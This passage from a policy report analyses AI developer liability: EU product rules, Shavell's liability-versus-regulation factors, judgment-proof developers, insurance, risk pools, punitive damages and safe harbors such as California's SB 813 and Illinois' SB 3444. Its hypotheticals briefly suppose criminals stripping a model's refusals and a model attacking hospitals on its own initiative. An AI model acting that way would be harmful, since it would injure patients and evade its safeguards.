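Even without the exclusion, Larkfield could argue that the model became defective only when the criminal removed its refusals. Legal 500 says that manufacturers can't use this defence for certain defects within their control, including those that come from software updates. Larkfield controls its hosted model but not the copies on other people's computers, so it could probably still use the defence for published weights. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) explains that somebody who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market also counts as its manufacturer. This would cover a person who uploaded a version of Larkfield's model without its safeguards, but such people are often anonymous and rarely have the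 money to pay large damages.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December, and some countries may be late in adopting them. Germany has passed its implementing law, but Spain was still at an early stage in October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A second proposed EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who must prove fault, but the Commission withdrew it. Brando Benifei of the European Parliament discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament is divided over whether to bring such rules back.

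Italy adopted its own rules before the rest of Europe. Since 30 September 2026, anyone harmed by an AI system there has been able to use new rules on disclosure and a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. If the presumption applied to the hospital patient's case, Larkfield would have to produce evidence that its model didn't cause her injury. It could still try to do so by pointing to another open model that the criminal might have used.

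## Whether liability deters releases that cannot be undone

A lawsuit like the hospital patient's can't retrieve published weights, so liability protects people from such a release only if the prospect of paying damages changes what the developer does beforehand. That depends on how much the developer thinks it could have to pay and how likely it thinks that is.

### Shavell's four factors applied to frontier models

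In 1984, Shavell compared liability with regulation using four factors: knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative cost. For frontier models, these factors don't all favour the same system.

Differences in what companies and regulators know about risk mostly favour liability. In a companion paper, Shavell models a regulator who can't tell companies apart and so sets one standard for all of them, based on the average risk. The more dangerous companies then take too little care and the safer ones too much. Under liability, each company can fit its precautions to its own risk. But so few companies train frontier models that a regulator could study each one separately.

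If the government can't share secret knowledge about weapons with Larkfield, the company may also underestimate the harm it might have to pay for, which weakens the deterrent further. Even without secrets, the strength of the deterrent depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. If five companies have similar models and disagree about the risk, the most optimistic of them will probably publish first, and everyone else will bear the harm if its estimate is wrong.

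Larkfield could afford the damages from an ordinary accident but not from a catastrophe, so ability to pay favours liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for catastrophes. The chance of a lawsuit depends more on how the company released the model. Shavell points out that companies may escape suit when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people, and the harm from an attack using published weights could be both.

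The fourth factor, cost, is harder to judge. Shavell notes in a 2005 survey that liability may save a significant amount when harm is unlikely, because courts act only after harm occurs, but that lawsuits become very expensive when millions of people have claims. Regulating a small industry might be fairly cheap by comparison. If supervising every frontier developer cost $100 million a year, it would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points.

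| Factor | Ordinary harm from a hosted model | Catastrophe from published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Favours liability | Favours liability, unless the government has information it can't share |
| Whether the developer can pay | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
| Whether anyone will sue it | Mostly favours liability | Favours regulation |
| Administrative cost | Favours liability | Unclear |

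Shavell concluded in 1984 that society broadly follows this scheme, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Bad advice from a chatbot looks like the first kind of risk, and a pathogen designed with published weights looks like the second, even if the same model was used for both.

His case for using liability and regulation together does not hold for a company with too little money or too small a chance of being sued. Such a company will do only what the regulator requires, so liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard. Whether this applies to a frontier developer depends on how much money it has and how likely it is to be sued.

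### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose that publishing Larkfield's weights carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster costing $200 billion, far worse than the $10 billion disasters in the earlier examples. For another $1 billion of computing, Larkfield could retrain the model without the most dangerous biological data, which would halve the chance. Retraining would then reduce the expected harm by

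(0.02 − 0.01) × $200 billion = $2 billion

This is twice what it costs, so Larkfield ought to do it.

But Larkfield has only $50 billion to lose. A company that couldn't pay the full damages a court might award is judgment-proof, and from its point of view any disaster above $50 billion costs the same. Even if it is strictly liable and certain to lose in court, retraining saves it only

(0.02 − 0.01) × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

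It would be spending $1 billion to save half that, so it declines.

Shavell's general formula has the company choose its precautions to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where x is its spending on precautions, p(x) is the chance of a disaster given that spending, q is the chance that the company has to answer for it, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. The last term is whichever of h and y is smaller. Without retraining, Larkfield's expected cost is $1 billion. With it, the total is $1.5 billion. (Strictly, the $1 billion it spends on retraining is no longer there for victims to claim, which raises the saving from $0.5 billion to $0.51 billion.)

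The calculation so far assumes that q, the chance of paying, is 1. But if an attacker has deleted his copy, or several open models could have done the same damage, victims may never prove that Larkfield's model was responsible. If q falls to one half, retraining saves Larkfield only $0.25 billion. Even a company that could pay the whole $200 billion would then only break even on retraining, so giving Larkfield more money would not by itself make retraining worthwhile.

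Negligence deters somewhat better than strict liability here. If a court would treat retraining as part of reasonable care, a company that retrains escapes liability, whereas a strictly liable company would still pay for half the original risk. Larkfield would then compare the $1 billion cost of retraining with the full $1 billion it expects to lose by doing nothing, and might or might not retrain. Shavell's survey makes the more general point that under negligence, a company whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm may still take proper care. But Larkfield has to believe that a court would know about retraining and require it. And if it has only an even chance of being held liable for the disaster, its expected loss falls to $0.5 billion and it again decides not to retrain.

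Good evidence shows that companies respond to incentives like these. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied what happened after the US Supreme Court, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for the clean-up costs of insolvent subsidiaries. Some federal appeals courts had already taken a narrow view of parents' responsibility, so the decision changed little for plants in their regions but gave the parents of plants elsewhere new protection. Akey and Appel compared the two groups of plants, using data on 6,953 parent companies and controlling for differences between parents and between chemicals.

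Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment didn't measurably change, which suggests that the plants polluted more because they took less care rather than because they produced more. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up, as Shavell's formula implies.

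The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. The subsidiaries were still liable after the ruling, so the study measured the effect of weakening liability, not removing it. Factories also pollute year after year, so companies can learn from experience what a clean-up costs. Still, the results are strong evidence that limits on liability affect safety. They also show how a company might make the problem worse on purpose. If Larkfield released its model through a subsidiary with assets of $2 billion, and courts respected the separation, retraining would save the group only $20 million.

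### The value of waiting

Larkfield could also test the model for another year before publishing it. The two-month delay in the earlier example cost $40 million, but a year is long enough for rivals to overtake the model, so suppose this delay costs $2 billion. Suppose too that the tests would certainly reveal the danger if it existed, and that Larkfield would then withhold the weights.

| | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to Larkfield |
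|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Test for a year first | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Offer a hosted model now | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

Larkfield would be better off publishing now, even though society would be better off if it waited. This is partly the judgment-proof problem again, since the company ignores most of the harm. The conflict is much worse because the release cannot be undone, as the comparison with the hosted model shows.

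Suppose that switching off the hosted model at the first signs of trouble prevents 95 per cent of the harm. A disaster then costs $10 billion, so a 2 per cent chance of one has an expected cost of $0.2 billion. This is far less than the cost of waiting, so an early release is justified. Larkfield can also afford to pay the $10 billion, so its expected cost matches society's and liability gives it the right incentive. Being able to withdraw the model therefore reduces the harm and also keeps damages within what Larkfield can pay, which makes the threat of a lawsuit an effective deterrent.

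Withdrawal may prevent less than 95 per cent of the harm, because switching off the model does nothing about a pathogen recipe that someone has already copied down. But if withdrawal prevents more than half the harm, early hosted release is still better for society than waiting. If it prevents at least three-quarters, the remaining damage is at most $50 billion, which Larkfield can still pay.

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Someone deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam, for example, should weigh that value along with the expected benefits and costs. If she waits and learns that the valley holds a rare species, she can still leave it alone, which she can't do if she learns this after flooding it.

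The same reasoning applies to Larkfield. Suppose that an open release would bring society $10 billion of benefits. Publishing now is worth $10 billion minus $4 billion of expected harm, or $6 billion. This is comfortably above zero, and anybody who thought the choice was between now and never would publish. After a year's testing, there is a 98 per cent chance that Larkfield can safely publish, so waiting is worth

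0.98 × $10 billion − $2 billion = $7.8 billion

Waiting is better by $1.8 billion, even though publishing immediately would also have been worthwhile.

The delay is justified only if the year's tests are likely enough to reveal the danger. The break-even chance is roughly one in two, so a one in three chance wouldn't be enough. After the biologists' inconclusive two months, Larkfield could reasonably doubt that a year would suffice. Supporters of open models could add that delay sometimes does irreversible harm too, since a patient may die while researchers wait for the model. That is a good reason to weigh the harm of delay carefully, but it doesn't show that the harm always outweighs the benefit of waiting.

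Larkfield could reduce the cost by offering the hosted model for a year and publishing the weights if nothing went wrong. If a year of use revealed the danger as reliably as a year of tests, this would be better for society than immediate publication if withholding the weights cost less than $3.8 billion. But the threat of liability would persuade Larkfield to wait only if withholding them cost it less than $0.8 billion. If the cost fell between those figures, a company that cared only about its own costs would publish the weights immediately.

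### Reputation, share price and survival

Besides lawsuits, the risk of losing its share value might restrain Larkfield. Its shareholders own a claim on future profits as well as present assets, and a disaster could wipe out both. If its shares were worth $120 billion, retraining would protect $1.2 billion of expected value, so Larkfield would pay for it. Google and Microsoft are each worth well over $1 trillion, so neither would be judgment-proof for a $200 billion disaster.

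This is probably the best reply to the calculation above, and it means the judgment-proof problem is less serious for the largest companies than people sometimes suggest. But it depends on the size of the disaster. At $10 million a death, $200 billion corresponds to 20,000 deaths. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion on the same basis, which is more than any company could pay. Uncertainty about who is responsible also weakens deterrence to some extent for large companies. If Larkfield's shareholders had an even chance of losing their $120 billion, retraining would protect only $0.6 billion.

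Investors can also reward a company for avoiding liability. According to Akey and Appel, the parent companies most exposed to the *Bestfoods* case gained about 1 per cent in value around the oral arguments, apparently because investors liked the prospect of weaker liability. The later rise in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives' pay increased when the share price became more volatile. Someone who holds stock options gains a lot if a gamble succeeds, but loses little more from a disastrous failure than from an ordinary one. Many people at AI start-ups also hold options, though that doesn't mean they would knowingly take such a gamble.

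Reputation works best when a company's customers are the people it might hurt. As Shavell's survey explains, customers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous to them, so the company has a reason to make it safer even without liability. The company has no such market incentive if the danger is to strangers. A business that downloads Larkfield's model for its accounts department is no more likely than anyone else to catch a disease that a terrorist designs with the model. Some customers would still avoid a company they blamed for a disaster, and some of its best engineers might leave. But those customers and engineers, like a court, would have to know whose model the terrorist had used.

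The risk of dying in a catastrophe themselves, which some people expect to make founders careful, adds very little deterrence for most of the disasters these laws cover. If 20,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States died at random, a founder's chance of being among them would be one in 17,000. Given the 2 per cent chance of a disaster, publishing the weights exposes her to a risk of death of about one in 850,000, which most people wouldn't give up $1 billion to avoid.

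Self-preservation should matter much more if the danger is that everyone dies. Even then, a founder who thinks only of her own life ignores billions of other deaths. She may also believe that holding back wouldn't make her much safer, because a rival will release a similar model next month anyway.

### Compulsory insurance

If a company can't pay for a disaster, the law could make it buy insurance. Larkfield wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be 2 per cent of $200 billion, or $4 billion, but Larkfield's expected loss without cover is only $1 billion. The other $3 billion would pay for harm that the company would otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell gives the same explanation for why people with few assets buy too little liability insurance.

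Compulsory cover works well if the insurer can see what precautions the company takes. Retraining the model would cost Larkfield $1 billion and reduce its fair premium from $4 billion to $2 billion, so it would have a financial reason to retrain, which is the best outcome for society. But if the insurer can't tell a safer model from a more dangerous one, it has to charge the same for both. Larkfield would then have full cover and no financial reason to retrain, so compulsory insurance would have made things worse. Shavell notes in his survey that in such cases it can even make sense to ban liability insurance.

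Underground fuel tanks are a good example of insurance working. Since the late 1980s, US rules have required petrol stations to show they can pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover per leak. Several states set up funds that covered every station at a price that didn't depend on its risk. In the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own, and station owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged less for safer tanks.

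*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan with those in neighbouring states that kept their funds. The share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the other states. This meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs. The insurers had given owners a reason to close or replace old tanks before they leaked.

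The study compared two kinds of insurance, so it doesn't show whether insured stations are more careful than uninsured ones. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), a second paper on fuel tanks, addresses that question more directly. It finds that fines after a leak give small companies too little incentive because they can declare bankruptcy, and that insurance can do better.

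An AI insurer would have a much harder job. A fuel-tank insurer can easily find out whether a tank is bare steel or fibreglass, and can learn from thousands of past leaks how much the difference matters. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes. An insurer could still ask whether Larkfield had fine-tuned the model before release, but it would have to guess how much that should lower the premium. The fuel-tank rules also required leak detectors and protection against rust, so even there insurance supplemented regulation rather than replacing it.

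Insurers have begun with losses they can price. Tran reported in January 2026 that major insurers were piloting policies for financial losses from generative AI, such as those caused by a chatbot inventing facts. In these cases, it is usually clear who lost money and how much. Tran doesn't expect private insurance to cope alone with catastrophic harm, and notes that in such fields the state sometimes has to act as reinsurer of last resort, covering losses above what private insurers will bear.

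An insurer can be judgment-proof too. If insurers would provide only $20 billion of risk-priced cover for Larkfield's model, the total at stake would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion. Retraining would then save the company $0.7 billion, still less than retraining would cost. The total at stake would have to exceed $100 billion to make retraining worthwhile, even assuming the victims can prove their case.

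### Pooling the risk among developers

AI developers could raise larger sums by sharing liability, as American nuclear power companies do. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to the excess, up to a limit. Suppose ten of Larkfield's rivals each agreed to pay up to $10 billion when the damages from a disaster exceed the responsible company's assets. Victims of a Larkfield disaster could then claim up to $150 billion, three times as much as from Larkfield alone.

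The pool would also give Larkfield's rivals a reason to care about the safety of its model. Retraining the model would reduce the rivals' expected payments by a total of $1 billion and save Larkfield $0.5 billion. The combined savings exceed the cost of retraining, so the group would want Larkfield to do it. But no single rival would gain more than $0.1 billion, so none would pay for the retraining alone. The pool would therefore need the power to inspect members' models and charge members with riskier models more. Members might be reluctant to let competitors inspect their laboratories, but they could appoint an outside inspector.

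Without those powers, the pool could have the opposite effect. Larkfield would still risk only its own $50 billion, and its rivals would pay for much of the rest. Victims would receive more, but Larkfield's incentive would be no stronger than before. The nuclear example also gives little support for replacing approval with liability, because American reactors need a government licence as well as insurance.

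### Charging owners, officers or the release itself

The *Bestfoods* evidence suggests another remedy, letting victims claim against whoever owns the developer. If Larkfield belonged to a group with $300 billion that had to pay those claims, retraining would save the group the full $2 billion. According to Shavell's survey, this kind of liability works best when the richer party has some control over the risky one. A parent company could order Larkfield to retrain the model, and a major lender could refuse to finance Larkfield unless it did. Small shareholders could do neither, so making them liable would deter investors without improving safety much.

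Officers usually have far less money than the company, so their personal wealth can't fill a gap of $150 billion. They can go to prison, though, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the ways to deter people who couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Like fines on officers, criminal liability works better against lies than against mistakes.

Lawmakers could instead charge Larkfield before it publishes. Shavell suggests a tax equal to the expected harm, which a company can often afford even when it couldn't pay for the actual harm. Here the tax would be $4 billion for the original model and $2 billion for the retrained one. Retraining would cost Larkfield $1 billion and save it $2 billion in tax, so it would retrain. If retraining weren't possible, the $4 billion tax would exceed the $2 billion cost of waiting, so Larkfield would test for a year first. A tax on release therefore addresses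 both the limits of the company's assets and the problem of timing, and nobody has to trace the harm afterwards.

The tax is difficult to set because somebody has to estimate the risk. If officials thought the chance of disaster was one in a thousand, they would set the tax at $0.2 billion, and Larkfield would pay it and publish. The state would also need to assess each model before release and adjust the tax for precautions, which requires most of the expertise of an approval office.

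A cruder rule would bar companies with less than a set amount of money from publishing the most capable models. Shavell calls minimum asset requirements a somewhat blunt instrument, since they also stop companies whose activities would do more good than harm. Requiring $100 billion would rule out Larkfield and almost every university, however safe their models were.

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

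Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts sometimes award on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to deter disasters too large for a company to pay for. A developer that caused a smaller harm that it could pay for would also pay for the larger, uninsurable risk it had taken. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the smaller harm, and doing so would also prevent the larger one if the same precautions worked against both.

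In Larkfield's case, retraining costs $1 billion and saves $0.5 billion, so another $0.5 billion of savings would close the gap. Suppose that the model also has a 10 per cent chance of helping someone cause a smaller biological accident, and that retraining would cut this to 5 per cent. If D is everything Larkfield would have to pay for the smaller accident, then

0.05 × D = $0.5 billion, so D = $10 billion

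Larkfield could afford that, and if it expected to pay at least that much, it would retrain the model. The incentive applies before the release, when the company can still change the model. Courts would not need a pandemic to test the company's responsibility, because victims of a smaller accident would sue.

This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, but if the victims of the accident lost $500 million, an award of $10 billion would be 20 times their loss. American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation. At that limit Larkfield would pay $5 billion in all, which would close only half the gap. The necessary award also grows when attacks are hard to trace. If Larkfield had only an even chance of being held liable for either accident, D would have to be $30 billion.

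In his survey, Shavell is generally sceptical of punitive damages because they can make companies spend too much on safety or abandon useful activities. He makes an exception when injurers often escape liability, because damages, like fines, then have to be larger to deter them. Weil's argument is broadly similar, since a bankrupt company escapes part of its liability even when it loses in court. But larger damages for the disaster wouldn't deter Larkfield any further, because it can't pay more than $50 billion whether the judgment is for $200 billion or $800 billion. Courts would have to award the extra damages for the smaller accidents instead.

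Punitive damages for smaller accidents can deter larger ones only if both have the same causes. If careless handling of biological data leads to both, the incentive works. If the most likely smaller harm is chatbot fraud, Larkfield will spend its money on preventing fraud and may not remove the biological data. A judge would also have to estimate how much disaster risk Larkfield had taken, using much the same evidence that officials would need to set a tax. The damages would deter Larkfield only if it expected them before it published the weights, and it has little reason to under present American limits on punitive damages.

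## Safe harbors that trade certification for protection from lawsuits

Punitive damages would increase a developer's liability for a careless release. By contrast, the safe harbors that several lawmakers have proposed would reduce or remove liability for developers that meet stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan or passing an outside review. Early drafts of SB 1047 included a narrow safe harbor for good-faith errors, but it excused only violations of the bill itself. Later proposals would protect developers from lawsuits by people their models injure.

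### What a victim must prove under each kind of protection

Suppose an outside certifier approved Larkfield's model before the company published the weights. The hospital patient still claims that Larkfield was careless to spend only two weeks testing the model's hacking abilities. What she has to prove depends on how much legal protection the certificate gives Larkfield.

At its weakest, the certificate is only evidence that Larkfield took care. The company can show it to the jury, and the patient can reply that the certifier never tried fine-tuning the model on hacking tools. The jurors decide how much weight to give the certificate, and the patient still has to prove everything she would without it.

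Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that Larkfield took care until the plaintiff produces evidence that it didn't. On its own, this adds little to Larkfield's protection, because the plaintiff already had to prove carelessness. If any credible evidence is enough to overcome the presumption, an expert who testifies that two weeks was too short will probably do it. Lawmakers can make the presumption much stronger by requiring clear and convincing evidence to overcome it.

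With an affirmative defence, Larkfield has to prove that it held a valid certificate. If it does, it wins even if the patient has shown that it tested carelessly. She can only dispute the certificate's validity or prove that an exception applies, such as intentional misconduct.

Under full immunity, she has no claim. Larkfield doesn't need to show anything about its conduct, and a judge can dismiss the case before her lawyers have seen any test results.

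| | What Larkfield must show | What the patient must prove | If she proves that carelessness caused her injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Nothing, though the certificate helps | Carelessness and causation | She wins |
| Rebuttable presumption | A valid certificate | Carelessness and causation, with enough evidence to overcome the presumption | She wins |
| Affirmative defence | A valid certificate | Carelessness and causation, plus an exception | She loses, unless an exception applies |
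| Full immunity | Nothing about its conduct | Nothing she proves is enough | She loses |

The big step is from a presumption to an affirmative defence, because a developer with an affirmative defence or any stronger protection can win even if it was careless. These labels can mislead, though, because an affirmative defence with very few exceptions is almost the same as immunity, and politicians often call a protection "immunity" even when the developer has to meet conditions to get it.

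### How California's SB 813 lost its legal protection

The March 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage would have had an affirmative defence if the model was certified at the time of the injury, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, called this "near total immunity".

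The defence also protected companies that used a certified model. The committee's staff imagined a firm that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but puts them on public streets anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. If the cars' software was certified, the pedestrian's family could not sue the firm or the developer.

The words "at the time of the injury" would have mattered a great deal for open weights, because certifiers had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. Larkfield's model might, for example, lose its certificate a year after release because a student had found a dangerous ability in it. Larkfield could switch off a hosted model and avoid most later claims, but if it had published the weights, it would face ordinary liability for all later injuries and have no way to prevent them. It was also unclear whether the certificate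 would cover a copy that a criminal had altered to remove the refusals.

The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier. Apart from Fathom and a group of academics and other experts, few people liked this version. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good private standards into account, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights when the standards were bad. The California Chamber of Commerce, representing businesses, complained that the criteria were vague and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise.

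McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that only developers could use. A victim could overcome this weak form of presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so the amendment removed most of the protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the amended bill, and the legislative tracker Plural Policy records that the committee held the bill back on 23 May.

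When the bill moved again in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't list it among the provisions or explain its removal. Cost may have played a part, since the same document repeats the budget staff's warning that a presumption could make trials longer and more complex. Opposition from lawyers and consumer groups probably mattered too. By July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer listed those groups as registered opponents, and the remaining opponents were trade associations.

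Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption. Its only remaining provision on lawsuits over harm from an AI system makes an audit of the system under one of the scheme's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is the weakest of the four protections, and SB 1047 used nearly the same words for its four signs of reasonable care. A judge would probably have let the jury hear about the audit even without this provision.

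The sentence is slightly odd because it concerns whether an audit took place, not what it found. Larkfield could mention that it had commissioned an audit even if the auditor had found serious faults, and the patient's lawyers would then read those faults to the jury. The audits also concern the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law so, as in Illinois, an auditor could approve those controls without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

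The scheme is voluntary. It starts on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the state has until the beginning of 2028 to write the criteria for choosing auditors.

### The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed

Illinois' SB 3444 required no certifier. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, a developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" if it had

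- published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release
- published a transparency report at the time of release
- not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A developer with a broadly similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Signing the Code makes a company's dealings with the European Commission more predictable, and in Illinois it would also have helped the company defeat a lawsuit from a disaster victim.

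The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill didn't protect developers from claims over smaller harms.

The bill would have had strange results for the hospital patient. If the attack injured only her, she could have sued. If the model attacked 200 hospitals by itself and seriously injured 100 people, she and the other 99 would have lost their claims, however careless Larkfield had been. If a criminal had directed the same attack step by step, they would have kept their claims. The injuries didn't have to happen in one incident, so someone who had a valid claim when 60 people were hurt might have lost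 it when the number reached 100.

The bill also removed liability for disasters whose damages a developer can afford to pay, which is where liability works best. In the earlier hosted example, Larkfield's expected damages were $200 million, and SB 3444 could have cut them to zero.

Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a victim might have argued that Larkfield was reckless to publish after its biologists said they couldn't rule out a danger. A company whose testers had never raised a doubt would have been safer from that argument, so the exception gave developers a reason not to ask their testers difficult questions.

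OpenAI endorsed the bill in April (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed it, and one of its officials called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in a statement to Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Weil told Munis that the bill offered nearly total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that the law typically ignores the injurer's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, which is the principle behind strict liability.

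In May OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said the company had testified for the bill for its other merits. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, the last location listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 instead.

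### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covers cases in which a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other licensed professional uses an AI product to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil suits over the product's errors if it had published a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and the specification for how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and update these documents within 30 days of discovering a new failure. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

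Under the RISE Act, as under SB 3444, a developer qualifies for protection through its own documents, but the RISE Act leaves the victim with somebody to sue. If a radiologist relies on Larkfield's model and misses a tumour, her patient can still claim against her, and she probably has insurance. The theory is that a trained professional who knows a tool's limits can check its work. This is reasonable for a legal brief, which a lawyer can read, but less so for a scan in which the model detects patterns that the radiologist can't see.

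The act wouldn't affect the hospital patient's claim, because the criminal wasn't a professional serving a client. Congress hadn't passed it by mid-October 2026.

| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, May 2025 | SB 813 as enacted | Illinois SB 3444 | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Affirmative defence | Rebuttable presumption | Evidence of care | Immunity, with conditions | Immunity, with conditions |
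| What earns it | An outside certificate | An outside certificate | An outside audit | The developer's own documents, or an agreement with the EU or a federal agency | The developer's own documents |
| Harms covered | Personal injury and property damage | The same | Any harm from an AI system | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, by listed routes | Errors during professional services |
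| Main exceptions | Intentional misconduct | Contrary evidence | None needed | Intentional or reckless conduct | Reckless or wilful conduct |
| Latest known status | Replaced | Replaced | Signed 9 September 2026 | Back in Assignments, 22 May 2026 | Not law by mid-October 2026 |

### When a safe harbor makes developers more careful

A good safe harbor can lead a company to buy a precaution that it wouldn't buy under liability alone. For example, a new safeguard might cost $0.7 billion and halve the risk from the open release, which has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save Larkfield only $0.5 billion, the same as retraining, so the company wouldn't buy it.

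Now suppose that a certifier will approve the model only with the safeguard, and that the certificate is a complete defence. Larkfield buys the safeguard, because spending $0.7 billion removes its entire expected liability of $1 billion, and the expected harm to society falls by $2 billion. A negligence rule offers a similar reward to a developer that takes due care, but Larkfield would have to guess what a court might demand several years later, whereas the certifier tells it before release. This is the strongest argument for reducing legal uncertainty, and it applies especially to open weights, because an outsider examines the model while the company can still withhold it.

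The safe harbor works only if the certifier insists on the safeguard. If it doesn't, Larkfield avoids the same $1 billion without spending anything. Even with a strict certifier, there is still a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and the victims would then get nothing from Larkfield, whereas before they could have claimed up to $50 billion. A fair version would need a compensation fund or compulsory insurance to replace the lawsuits.

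Protection based on a developer's own documents can't work this way because the developer writes the conditions. A vague plan already helps a company avoid a fine under SB 53, and under SB 3444 it could have helped a company avoid liability for a catastrophe.

Outside certifiers need clients, and the Judiciary Committee's staff expected them to compete by lowering their standards, in a "race to the bottom". Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities whose sellers were paying them. The pressure could be worse with frontier AI, because there are so few developers that losing one as a client might cost a certifier a third of its income.

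The enacted SB 813 bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. This stops Larkfield from paying extra for a clean report, but Larkfield can still hire a more lenient auditor next year. The state could prevent that by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. It could also let victims sue an auditor who had approved a model carelessly. The March 2025 text did neither, and its harshest penalty for a bad certifier was the loss of its designation.

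A strong safe harbor can also make a company stop fixing problems once it has the certificate. Suppose Larkfield learns of a new way around its hosted model's safeguards. The fix costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm. If Larkfield has an even chance of being held liable for that harm, the fix reduces its expected liability by $15 million, so it goes ahead. If it has a complete defense, the fix saves it nothing, unless the certifier hears about the problem and threatens to withdraw the certificate. A safe harbor therefore needs a duty to report new dangers and a certifier that acts on them, though neither would help once the model's weights were public.

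Treating certification only as evidence avoids most of these problems, because a careless company can still lose in court. But it may attract few developers. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained in January 2026 that SB 813 "lacks clear incentives", which was a fair criticism by then. Some companies may want an audit anyway to reassure customers. Fathom compared its plan to American accounting standards and to LEED certificates for green buildings, which companies seek out. But investors can still sue a company that follows accounting standards, so Fathom's examples support outside standards more than immunity.

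Lawmakers who want every developer to have an audit can require one, as Illinois has done. Offering legal protection to attract volunteers makes sense mainly where lawmakers can't get a requirement passed.

### What the companies asked for in September 2026

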